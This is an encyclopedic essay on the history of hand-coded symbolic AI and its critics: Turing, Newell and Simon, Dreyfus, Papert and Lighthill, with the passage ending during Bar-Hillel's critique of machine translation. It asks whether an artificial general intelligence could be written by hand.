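# Whether artificial general intelligence can be written by hand, and why many who built early AI systems came to doubt it

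## What it would mean to write a general intelligence by hand

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and perform roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. For about half a century after the field of AI began in the 1950s, most attempts to build one relied on programmers and subject experts to write down facts about the world and rules for drawing conclusions from them, which a computer then ran. This approach, called symbolic AI, represents facts and rules as explicit, readable symbols and manipulates them by logic or search. In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland called it "good old-fashioned AI", usually shortened to GOFAI. Several researchers who built symbolic systems later concluded that the approach would not reach general intelligence. The strongest AI programs today are instead trained models, programs whose behaviour comes mainly from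 numerical parameters that an automatic procedure adjusts using data or experience.

Researchers disagree about what "roughly the full range" should mean. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, proposes testing for it with the batteries of tasks that psychologists use on people, and judges that the AI systems of the time fell short. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this bar, arguing that human cognition is not general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades generality in levels, so that a program that copes with most human cognitive domains ranks below one that can do everything people can. The choice of definition affects how hard an AGI would be to write by hand. An AGI needs the facts of nearly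 every subject, rather than just one, or some way to acquire them. If the measure is speed of adaptation, no stock of written facts is enough by itself.

### Knowledge, reasoning and learning

Suppose programmers want a program that can answer questions about an ordinary kitchen. They could write its knowledge by hand, as statements such as "a cup is a container" and "liquid runs out of an overturned container". They could also write its reasoning procedure, which combines those statements with the fact that someone has knocked over a full cup and derives that the table is wet. Or they could write only a learning procedure, which turns examples into a program that gives the right answers.

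In a neural network, the commonest kind of trained model, people choose how the numerical parameters connect to one another, a measure L of how wrong the network's answers are, and a rule for changing each parameter w. In its simplest form the rule is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

which means: move each number a small step (of size η) in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. Nothing in that line concerns cups. Whatever the network comes to store about cups arrives from the examples, as numbers that nobody typed and that people find hard to read.

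A hand-coded system is normally one whose knowledge and rules of reasoning were written by people rather than fitted to data. A trained model also contains hand-written code, since somebody wrote its learning procedure. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) noted that a learning machine can seem paradoxical, because its rules change as it learns even though fixed rules determine everything it does. He answered that the rules that change are more modest ones that claim only temporary validity, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which stays the same while ordinary laws change under it. Supporters and critics of hand-coding both write programs, so their disagreement is about how much of the machine's content people should write.

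### Three ways to doubt it

People who doubt that anyone will write an AGI may be making different claims, and different evidence would disprove each one.

The most sweeping doubt is that no program could be generally intelligent, however it came about. Turing examined a well-known argument for this claim from mathematical logic. Suppose a digital computer with unlimited storage answers yes-or-no questions. One can describe a second machine, related to the computer in a fairly simple way, and ask the computer whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. The computer must answer some questions of this form wrongly or never answer them. The logician Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931, that any sufficiently powerful logical system, if consistent, contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The mathematics is sound, but it counts against machines only if human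 minds are free of such limits. The sceptic claims they are, and Turing replied that nobody had proved it. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has outdone only that machine, not all machines at once.

A more modest doubt is about labour. Perhaps a generally intelligent program is possible, but people could not write its knowledge and reasoning rules in any feasible time, either because there is too much to write or because nobody can say what the rules are. Turing accepted a good part of this. It appeared to him impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights, since a rule to stop at red and another to go at green do not cover a fault that shows both together. He denied only that this proves people are not machines. Rules of conduct are precepts a person can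 consciously follow, whereas a machine needs only laws of behaviour, regularities such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", and failing to find such laws does not show that there are none. To illustrate this, he had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough about the program from its replies to predict the next one. Although he did not use it this way, the example also lends some support to the labour claim, because if watching the replies of so small a program does not reveal its rules, watching people talk and act is a poor way to recover the rules of a mind.

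Another view is that people could write an AGI by hand given enough time, but that training will produce one first. This is a prediction about relative speed and cost. The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" supports this kind of prediction, since it holds that general methods which exploit growing computing power have tended to beat built-in human knowledge.

Neither the labour claim nor the training-first claim depends on the impossibility claim. The training-first claim contradicts it, because a trained model is itself a program running on a digital computer. A generally intelligent trained model would refute the impossibility claim without affecting the labour claim. Someone can therefore give up on hand-coding without giving up on thinking machines. Turing, an early example, was confident that machines would eventually hold their own in conversation but doubted that anyone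 should write such a machine directly.

### Turing's estimate and the child machine

Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits could play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He based the storage figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He inclined toward the lower estimates, supposed that most of the capacity was used for visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if the game required more than 10⁹. He estimated that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained twice that amount.

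He then asked how long it would take to write. His own rate was about a thousand digits of program a day, so

10⁹ digits ÷ 10³ digits a day = 10⁶ person-days, or about 3,000 person-years.

A million days of work would take sixty people fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That is 3,000 person-years, with each person working 333 days a year. At a more ordinary 250 days a year, the total is 4,000 person-years, and finishing in fifty years would take eighty people.

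Turing's figure of three thousand person-years hardly supports the labour claim by itself, since governments and companies have paid for larger projects. But the figure leaves out much of the work. The labour rises in proportion to the storage, so 10¹⁵ digits, the top of the range for the brain, would take three billion person-years. The figure also allows for no mistakes, and it is for a program that can manage five minutes of passable conversation, which is much less than AGI. Most seriously, it counts only the time spent typing. Turing's sixty workers would already have to know what to write, and nobody did. On the other hand, programmers now get through the digits far faster, because a thousand binary digits is only about 125 characters of modern text and later programming languages let one written line replace many machine instructions. It seems best to read the figure as a rough order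 of magnitude for the easier half of the job. Cyc, the project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge by hand, later took labour on roughly this scale.

Turing concluded only that some quicker method "seems desirable". He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so a programmer who writes an adult mind directly has to write the results of all three. He suggested writing a child's mind instead and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that something like it would be easy to program. He also assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The work saved depends on both guesses, and he had little evidence for either.

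Turing did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this process with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He thought the process should be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it.

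Turing proposed teaching the machine with rewards and punishments. A reward makes the events that led up to it more likely to happen again, and a punishment makes them less likely. But a teacher who used only these signals could convey very little, because the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before finding it. So Turing also wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a symbolic language.

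Turing left open how much the child machine should have from the start. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference built in, with most of its memory filled with propositions marked as established facts, conjectures, statements by an authority and so on. If the teacher told the second kind of machine to do its homework, it would record that the teacher said so, combine this with the stored proposition that everything the teacher says is true, and derive the order as a well-established fact. It would be built to then start on the homework. Such a machine falls between a hand-coded system and a trained model, because its reasoning would be written by hand and its knowledge taught. Turing expected the difficulty to lie in choosing among the very large number of moves that the rules of logic permit at every step. This choice makes the difference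 between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", though both may reason soundly. He had built one child machine and taught it a few things, but he admitted that his teaching methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

For some decades, most researchers still tried to write the adult mind directly. Two of them, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had produced some of the first reasoning programs in the 1950s, and they later gave the approach its best-known theoretical statement. Their Turing Award lecture, printed as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976), defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger structures called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression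 designates an object if having the expression lets the machine affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. For example, the stored word "cup" designates a cup if a robot can use the word to reach for the cup or to steer its arm round it. The machine must also be able to interpret expressions, which means that when an expression designates a process, the machine can carry it out.

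Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour of the same scope as human action, suited to the system's ends and adapted to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. "Necessary" means that anything that shows general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized further so that it shows general intelligence.

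Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical claim, and its two halves, necessity and sufficiency, call for different evidence. A single generally intelligent creature or machine that does not work by symbols would refute necessity. Sufficiency is much harder to refute, because when one program fails, another on the same machine might still succeed. As evidence for sufficiency, they pointed to the growing list of working programs in chess, language, vision and design. For necessity, they pointed to psychological studies in which symbolic programs modelled how people solve problems. They also counted the lack of a specific rival theory of how intelligence might work as evidence. That was a fair point in 1976, but trained neural networks are now a specific and working rival.

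If a network's parameters count as symbols because they are physical patterns in a computer's memory, then so does every pattern of bits, and the hypothesis is only that a general-purpose computer can produce intelligence. Proponents of trained models already accept that. Newell and Simon observed that their definition closely resembles a description of any general-purpose computer, but they insisted that the hypothesis was a specific claim about how intelligent systems are built.

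Sufficiency is incompatible with the impossibility claim. It has no bearing on the labour claim, because it concerns how a machine could be organized, not who could do the work or how soon. Someone could accept the hypothesis and still never finish the program. Newell and Simon mentioned the labour only in passing, remarking that each major new undertaking had inevitably required "a substantial system-building effort". They treated this as one reason for the pace of progress so far, not as a limit on the method. But if every new domain requires an effort of that size, the central question is how much work it would take to build a machine competent in all of them.

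### Transhumanists and singularitarians

Confidence that machine intelligence was coming did not depend on symbolic AI. A transhumanist favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits. A singularitarian expects machine intelligence to exceed the human level and transform the world, and usually wants to help bring this about safely. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian", and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky then narrowed its meaning. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky reserved it for people who think it desirable to create a greater-than-human intelligence and who work to that end. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later used it more loosely. Some singularitarians did plan to write the machine by hand. Yudkowsky, for example, proposed a "seed AI", an initial program able to understand and improve its own design. But singularitarians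 also expected faster hardware and the simulation of a brain neuron by neuron to be routes to machine intelligence.

The idea they shared goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good expected the machine to learn its knowledge rather than have people write it. He thought it would most likely contain a vast artificial neural network, which would learn from positive and negative reinforcement under instruction like a child's. He suggested that its designers might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because the network would largely handle meaning itself.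 He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, would cost perhaps a hundred billion dollars.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea as the Singularity. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. All but the last depend on better hardware, and he based his dates on its steady improvement, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He had much less to say about software. He expected developing it to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware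 had substantially overtaken the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than creating pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people. Vinge allowed that none of this might happen. In that case, hardware would become very powerful but nothing would ever "wake up" on it, and its improvement would level off because nobody could automate the work of designing it.

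## The General Problem Solver, Simon's forecasts and Dreyfus's critique

Newell and Simon's confidence in symbol systems came from programs they had built. In 1956, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, they produced the Logic Theorist, which looked for proofs in elementary logic. It started from the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and kept each theorem it proved for later use.

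The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that became the target after a substitution, or after rewriting a connective using its definition. If it found none, it looked for a known statement "A implies B" whose second half matched the target, and took A as its new problem. To prove "A implies C", it could also find a known "A implies B" and take "B implies C" as the new problem.

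One of the theorems is that if p implies not-p, then not-p. One axiom is "if A or A, then A". Substituting not-p for A gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be replaced with "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem.

A program that wrote out every possible proof, shortest first, would eventually reach this one, but there would soon be too many candidates to handle. The Logic Theorist instead used heuristics, rules of thumb that tell a program which options to try first. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Newell, as a student, had taken every class given by the mathematician George Polya, whose *How to Solve It* taught heuristic reasoning. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) reports that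 admirers thought its proof of theorem 2.85 more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's.

The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes. It used no heuristics, only a procedure guaranteed to settle any statement in this part of logic. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded that heuristics were a handicap in such simple domains. He seems right about these theorems, but Newell and Simon wanted methods for the many problems that have no guaranteed procedure.

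### Means-ends analysis

Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), separated the method of search from the subject matter. It used means-ends analysis, which compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks for an action that reduces it. Suppose there are three pegs, with a small disc on top of a large one on the left peg. The task is to move both discs to the right peg, one at a time, without ever putting the large disc on the small one.

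1. The program compares the start with the goal. Both discs are on the wrong peg, and it deals with the large disc first.
2. It looks up which action would remove that difference, and finds "move the large disc to the right peg".
3. It checks whether the rules allow the move. They don't, because the small disc is in the way, so clearing the small disc becomes a subgoal.
4. The small disc must leave the left peg and must not block the right one, so the program moves it to the middle.
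5. The large disc can now go to the right peg.
6. The program compares again. Only the small disc is out of place, and one more move finishes the puzzle.

The programmer had to supply a way of describing the board, the legal moves and their conditions, a list of differences that matter, a table showing which moves reduce which differences, and a ranking of the differences by difficulty. The ranking makes the program deal with the large disc first. If the program started by moving the small disc to the right peg, that disc would block the large one and have to be moved off again, which makes four moves instead of three.

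GPS solved the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle and others of similar difficulty. It was general in that it used the same search method on all of them, but someone had to write new descriptions and tables for each one. A GPS that could handle any problem would need such tables for every kind of problem, and means-ends analysis could not produce them.

Dreyfus found the same dependence in a version of GPS that planned its logic proofs. Newell, Shaw and Simon had divided its twelve rules into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes to an expression, and four "inessential" ones, such as changing "P or Q" to "Q or P". The program ignored the inessential details, solved the simplified problem, and used that solution as a plan for the full one. Dreyfus objected that people had sorted the rules before the programming began, and that seeing which features of a problem are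 essential is most of what people mean by insight. This is a good objection to the generality of GPS, but it does not show that no program could learn to do the sorting.

Newell wrote in 1962 that most of the problems of organizing such programs remained at least partly unsolved. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997) describes him focusing more and more on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept his early programs from growing into a general theory of mind. He kept working on symbolic programs until the end of his career.

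### How fast the possibilities multiply

If each position in a game allows b moves, then looking d moves ahead means considering b × b × … × b, or b^d, sequences. This exponential growth is the combinatorial explosion. The MIT mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, took 30 as a plausible average for chess and 7 for checkers. A heuristic that discards unpromising moves makes b smaller:

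| Moves considered at each position (b) | Sequences six moves deep (b⁶) | Depth reached with a billion sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 729,000,000 | about 6 |
| 7 | 117,649 | between 10 and 11 |
| 3 | 729 | almost 19 |

Cutting the moves considered at each turn in chess from 30 to 7 reduces the work at depth six by a factor of about 6,200, but the growth is still exponential. A game in which each player moves forty times has d = 80, and even with only three moves considered at each turn there are about 10³⁸ sequences. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years.

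Discarding moves can also mean discarding the best one. Dreyfus complained that every known chess heuristic either threw away some good moves or left the growth uncontrolled. Alpha-beta pruning partly answers this complaint. It skips only lines that cannot change the final choice, so the program picks the same move as before. At best it reduces b^d sequences to roughly 2 × b^(d/2), or from 729 million to about 54,000 for six moves of chess. That roughly doubles the depth a machine can reach, but the number of sequences still grows exponentially with depth.

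In Britain, the Science Research Council, the government body that funded university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. His survey appeared with replies by other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). After two months of reading and consultation, he divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" category centred on building robots. He found progress most disappointing in the bridge category. He named the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the field's disappointments, because methods that worked with a small amount of knowledge broke down as the amount grew. The report led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

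The Stanford AI researcher John McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known of the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He conceded that some colleagues had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. He also conceded that people who believed any problem could be fitted into the GPS scheme had published mistaken predictions based on that belief. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended AI's contribution to psychology in a reply printed with the survey, and McCarthy and Donald Michie of Edinburgh debated Lighthill on television in June 1973.

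McCarthy was right that the diagnosis was old, but that did not mean the problem had been solved. Lighthill also complained that programs succeeded only when people put in detailed knowledge of the subject. McCarthy replied that the difficulty lay in finding ways to represent knowledge in a program, and that most researchers thought they needed more progress on this before machines could acquire knowledge for themselves. Trained models later acquired a great deal of knowledge without anyone first working out how to represent it.

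### Four forecasts for 1967

Simon made the field's best-known predictions at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. They appeared the next year in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He told his audience that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", and made four forecasts for the next ten years.

Simon forecast that a digital computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program that he had written with Newell and Shaw. The strongest programs of 1968 were well below master level, according to AGIRecord, an online register of AI predictions. The forecast came true in May 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions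 a second on special-purpose chips and scored them with a formula that its programmers had largely designed by hand.

Simon had a different kind of program in mind. The biographical article *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts his chess programs, which imitated the selective search of human players, with stronger ones that used massive computing power to make up for a lack of chess knowledge. McCarthy, too, had expected master-level play to require programs that recognized the patterns behind "chess ideas". He bet £250 that programs would do much better by 1978, and lost.

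Simon also forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. None had done so by 1967. In 1996, a theorem prover called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement about algebra posed in the 1930s. This was a clear early case of a program settling an open question, though mathematicians could reasonably disagree about whether the result was important enough to count. Enthusiasts had made larger claims about much smaller results. Dreyfus tells how the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for its proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Ashby said the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, but Pappus had published it around AD 300.

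The forecast about music was that critics would accept a computer's compositions as having considerable aesthetic value. Computers were already composing by 1957, but critics did not accept their work in this way in the next decade. The forecast is worded too loosely for anyone to say exactly when it came true.

The last forecast was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Taken literally, it failed. But McCarthy could fairly say in his reply to Lighthill that psychologists had begun to explain behaviour by internal data structures that nobody can observe directly, an idea they had taken from AI. Of the four forecasts, this one seems to have come closest to succeeding within a few years of its date.

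In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that their forecasts for mathematics and music required only moderate extrapolation from existing programs. The rate at which search grows is a reason to distrust such extrapolation. If each further step multiplies the work by 30, a program that easily manages four steps may still be far from managing eight.

### What Dreyfus thought was missing

Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT and never built an AI system. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organization where Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked on computers, hired him as a consultant to evaluate the AI work led by Newell and Simon. He reported that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had succeeded early and then met unexpected difficulty, while pattern recognition had no easy successes even at the start. He thought the difficulties in all four areas arose because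 people deal with these tasks in ways that step-by-step programs cannot copy.

His best-developed example is a spoken report that Newell and Simon recorded from a chess player. The player notices that an opposing rook is undefended, then works through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out" and agreed that computers can do it. But players consider fewer than a hundred positions in choosing a move, so the player can't have noticed the rook by consciously checking everything. Simon supposed that players searched unconsciously, with good heuristics. Dreyfus asked why, if the unconscious search was so good, it didn't continue until it found the best move, and, if it wasn't, what the player gained by switching to a slow conscious version. He concluded that cues from all over the board affect what looks promising without the player considering them one by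 one.

This argument doesn't rule out that the fast process is a computation, because a program could sensibly use a fast, rough process to pick candidates for a slow, careful one to check. The change from one process to the other does show that the player cannot report how the fast one works, so a programmer who wants to write it down has to get the rules from another source.

Dreyfus's argument about relevance causes more trouble for hand-written programs. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past performance, but it might also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program that examined every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that ignored some kinds of fact would sometimes miss the decisive one. Adding a second program to select the relevant facts doesn't solve the problem, because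 that program needs its own criteria of relevance. Definitions have a similar problem. Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced mate is coming, and some of those judgements depend on which pieces are in danger.

In 1965 Dreyfus argued that the field's main error was the "associationist assumption" that all thinking breaks down into simple, determinate operations. As evidence against it, he cited Newell and Simon's own comparison of GPS with a person solving the same logic problem, which listed five mismatches. At one point the person went back and corrected an earlier step, and nothing in GPS corresponded to that.

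In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) divided the error into four assumptions. The biological assumption is that the brain works by discrete operations, like a set of on-off switches. The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying rules to pieces of information. The epistemological assumption is that rules can capture everything people know how to do, whether or not people follow those rules. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts that symbols can represent independently of one another.

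A hand-coded AGI does not depend on all four assumptions. Its builders could admit that brains are nothing like switches and that people follow no inner rules, so long as they could find some set of rules that produced the right behaviour. They do need the epistemological assumption, or something close to it, and Dreyfus challenged it by pointing to skill. He traced the demand for explicit rules back to Plato, who held that cooks working by taste have no real knowledge because they cannot state what they do. Dreyfus thought such skill was the normal case. In his account, people's bodies, needs and purposes already make some things stand out, so people do not collect neutral facts and then work out which ones matter.

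### Papert's reply and the chess game

Papert read Dreyfus as making three claims: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs had already achieved. He thought that knowing a limit existed could not guide research unless one also knew where it was. He replied to the horse-racing example that people miss decisive facts too. Nobody is quick-witted and well informed enough to consider everything, he argued, so a machine that sometimes fails where a person succeeds has a weakness that people share. He said Dreyfus was asking machines for superhuman intelligence and then criticizing them for lacking ordinary intelligence.

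He also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, using a theory that "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". This criticism has held up, since a computer a million times as powerful may be able to do by search what its predecessor could not, as happened in chess.

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. When a computing newsletter printed the game beside his remark, he protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction, and the sentence does read that way. But he had also put chess in a class of activities where significant progress "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and Deep Blue, a largely hand-coded program on a digital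 machine, later refuted that claim.

Papert treated Dreyfus as an amateur who misread technical papers and took the failure of one algorithm for the failure of all. Some of the examples support this, such as Dreyfus's habit of assuming that a computer can find an item in a long list only by checking each entry in turn. But Anthony Oettinger, who had built an early mechanical dictionary for translation, called Dreyfus a "critical layman" with a proper role in assessing publicly funded science. In his preface to the 1972 book, he said that the field should correct Dreyfus's mistakes and use what he had right. Dreyfus's lack of programming experience was a good reason to check his claims about algorithms, but it had little bearing on his claims about how people recognize a face or understand a remark.

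### Written rules and digital computers

Dreyfus meant his conclusions to apply to digital computers in general, not only to programs with hand-written rules. He granted that the brain is a physical device and that a digital computer could in principle solve equations describing it. But he thought this was impracticable, because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take too long. In 1965 he placed translating natural language and recognizing varied, distorted patterns in an area "totally intractable" for digital machines. Trained models running on digital computers now do both, so his claim was wrong about digital computers in general.

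The same arguments are much stronger against hand-written rules. If people recognize a face without being able to list the features they use, a programmer can't get the list by asking them. If endlessly many facts may bear on a decision, nobody can write a rule for each. This is the stronger form of the labour claim, in which the obstacle is that nobody can say what the rules are. It does not prove that no rules exist, and Turing had already warned against that inference. A learning procedure avoids the obstacle because it needs examples of the right answer, not a statement of how people reach it.

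Dreyfus came close to describing such a machine when he quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer in which "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That describes a neural network fairly well, since its individual parameters seldom have a function anyone can name. Dreyfus took Shannon to mean a new kind of hardware, but a differently organized program on a digital computer turned out to be enough. Two decades later, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, he and his brother drew a better distinction between a school of AI that manipulated symbols by logic and one that simulated neurons and studied learning, and they sympathized with the second.

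Dreyfus's claim about the body applies to any machine without a body, however it is programmed. Models trained only on text can translate and hold a conversation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim if the claim is about performance. A defender could reply that these models do not really understand what they write, but Dreyfus had said his argument was about whether digital computers could exhibit intelligent behaviour.

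## Translation programs, ELIZA and SHRDLU: why their researchers turned sceptical

Unlike Dreyfus, who judged AI programs without having built one, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, Joseph Weizenbaum and Terry Winograd all worked on getting computers to handle ordinary language. All three later criticised the field's ambitions. Language is a severe test of hand-coding because people can talk about anything they know.

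### The first translation programs

Bar-Hillel came to machine translation from philosophy. Fandom's *Yehoshua Bar-Hillel* describes him as a major disciple of Rudolf Carnap, who studied language with the tools of formal logic. He started work on machine translation at MIT in May 1951. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he recalled that a year after starting, he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on it. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about three million dollars a year.

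A public demonstration in New York in January 1954 contributed to this growth. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University had gone to a 1952 conference on machine translation as a sceptic, and left convinced that researchers needed to show the public it was feasible. Georgetown and IBM then programmed an IBM 701 computer to translate just over sixty Russian sentences into English. The system had 250 words and six grammar rules (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). The programmers attached tags to the words, and a tag could make the machine swap two words, choose between two meanings, leave a word out or add one. For instance, Russian puts the two words of "major general" in the opposite order, so their tags made the machine reverse them.

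Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported Dostert's estimate that scientific and technical literature in general might need up to a hundred such tags. He also predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. But the six rules only had to cover sentences the organizers had chosen, so the demonstration gave little idea of how many rules other sentences would need. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the demonstration proved nothing to the few experts but turned the subject into a contest for international prestige.

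Bar-Hillel already had doubts before the demonstration. In *Machine Translation* (1953), he thought that accurate translation without human help was out of the question in the near future. It would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that could learn, or some combination of the two. He looked up every word of one German sentence of average difficulty to show how much a simple mechanical dictionary leaves undecided. The reader had to choose among some 50,000 combinations of English words, not counting the prepositions. He recommended that the machine make a rough translation and a person edit it.

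### "The box was in the pen"

By 1960 Bar-Hillel had gone further, writing that he had an almost complete demonstration that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". He set it out in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, using a four-sentence story: Little John was looking for his toy box, he found it, the box was in the pen, and John was very happy.

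Bar-Hillel considered the sentence "The box was in the pen", assuming that "pen" could mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader picks the enclosure at once, but he claimed that no existing or imaginable program would. Grammar does not help, because both meanings are nouns that fit the sentence. A rule based on nearby words is unreliable too. A program that chose the writing tool whenever "inkstand" appeared would be right about "the pen was in the inkstand" but wrong about "the inkstand was in the pen".

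Readers settle the matter by knowing roughly how big things are. Their reasoning needs only three statements:

- If x is in y, then x is smaller than y.
- A writing pen is smaller than a toy box.
- A toy box is smaller than a playpen.

A box inside a writing pen would have to be smaller than the pen, which contradicts the second statement. Reading "pen" as "playpen" creates no contradiction. As Macklovitch (1995) pointed out, a program needs both these facts and the ability to reason about them.

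A programmer could type the three statements in a minute, and Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they shouldn't just give the machine such knowledge. He answered that the machine would need "a universal encyclopedia", an idea he thought hardly worth discussing. (Lenat's Cyc project later tried to supply much of what such an encyclopedia would leave unstated.) The next ambiguous sentence will depend on different facts. A translator may need to know some physics to decide whether "slow" in "slow neutrons and protons" also applies to the protons. Even the rule about size needs exceptions for phrases like "a country in a crisis" and "a mistake in a plan".

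Bar-Hillel added that the number of facts people know is, in a sense, infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on. This part of the argument is weak, since a short rule of arithmetic produces the whole list, and he granted that a machine might make the same inferences. His better point was that nobody had proposed a way to make a machine draw them when a person would. Dreyfus later raised the same difficulty about relevance. Nobody can list in advance everything that the next sentence might require a reader to know, even though each sentence requires only limited knowledge.

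He also explained why early success had misled people. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain. The job looks almost finished, but the remaining four words are the hard ones. He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the first four-fifths, and a few per cent to be impossible.

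Bar-Hillel conceded that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare in scientific writing, and that a whole article might contain none. But his conclusion required only that they occur sometimes, because a person would then have to check everything.

The translation researcher Oettinger (1963) agreed with the main outlines of the critique. The United States government then asked for an outside assessment, and in 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect", as Nelson (1967) reported in *Science*. The committee counted only translation without human editing. Twelve years earlier, Dostert had predicted that the field would need three to five years. American funding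 for machine translation fell sharply after the report.

### How machines learned to translate

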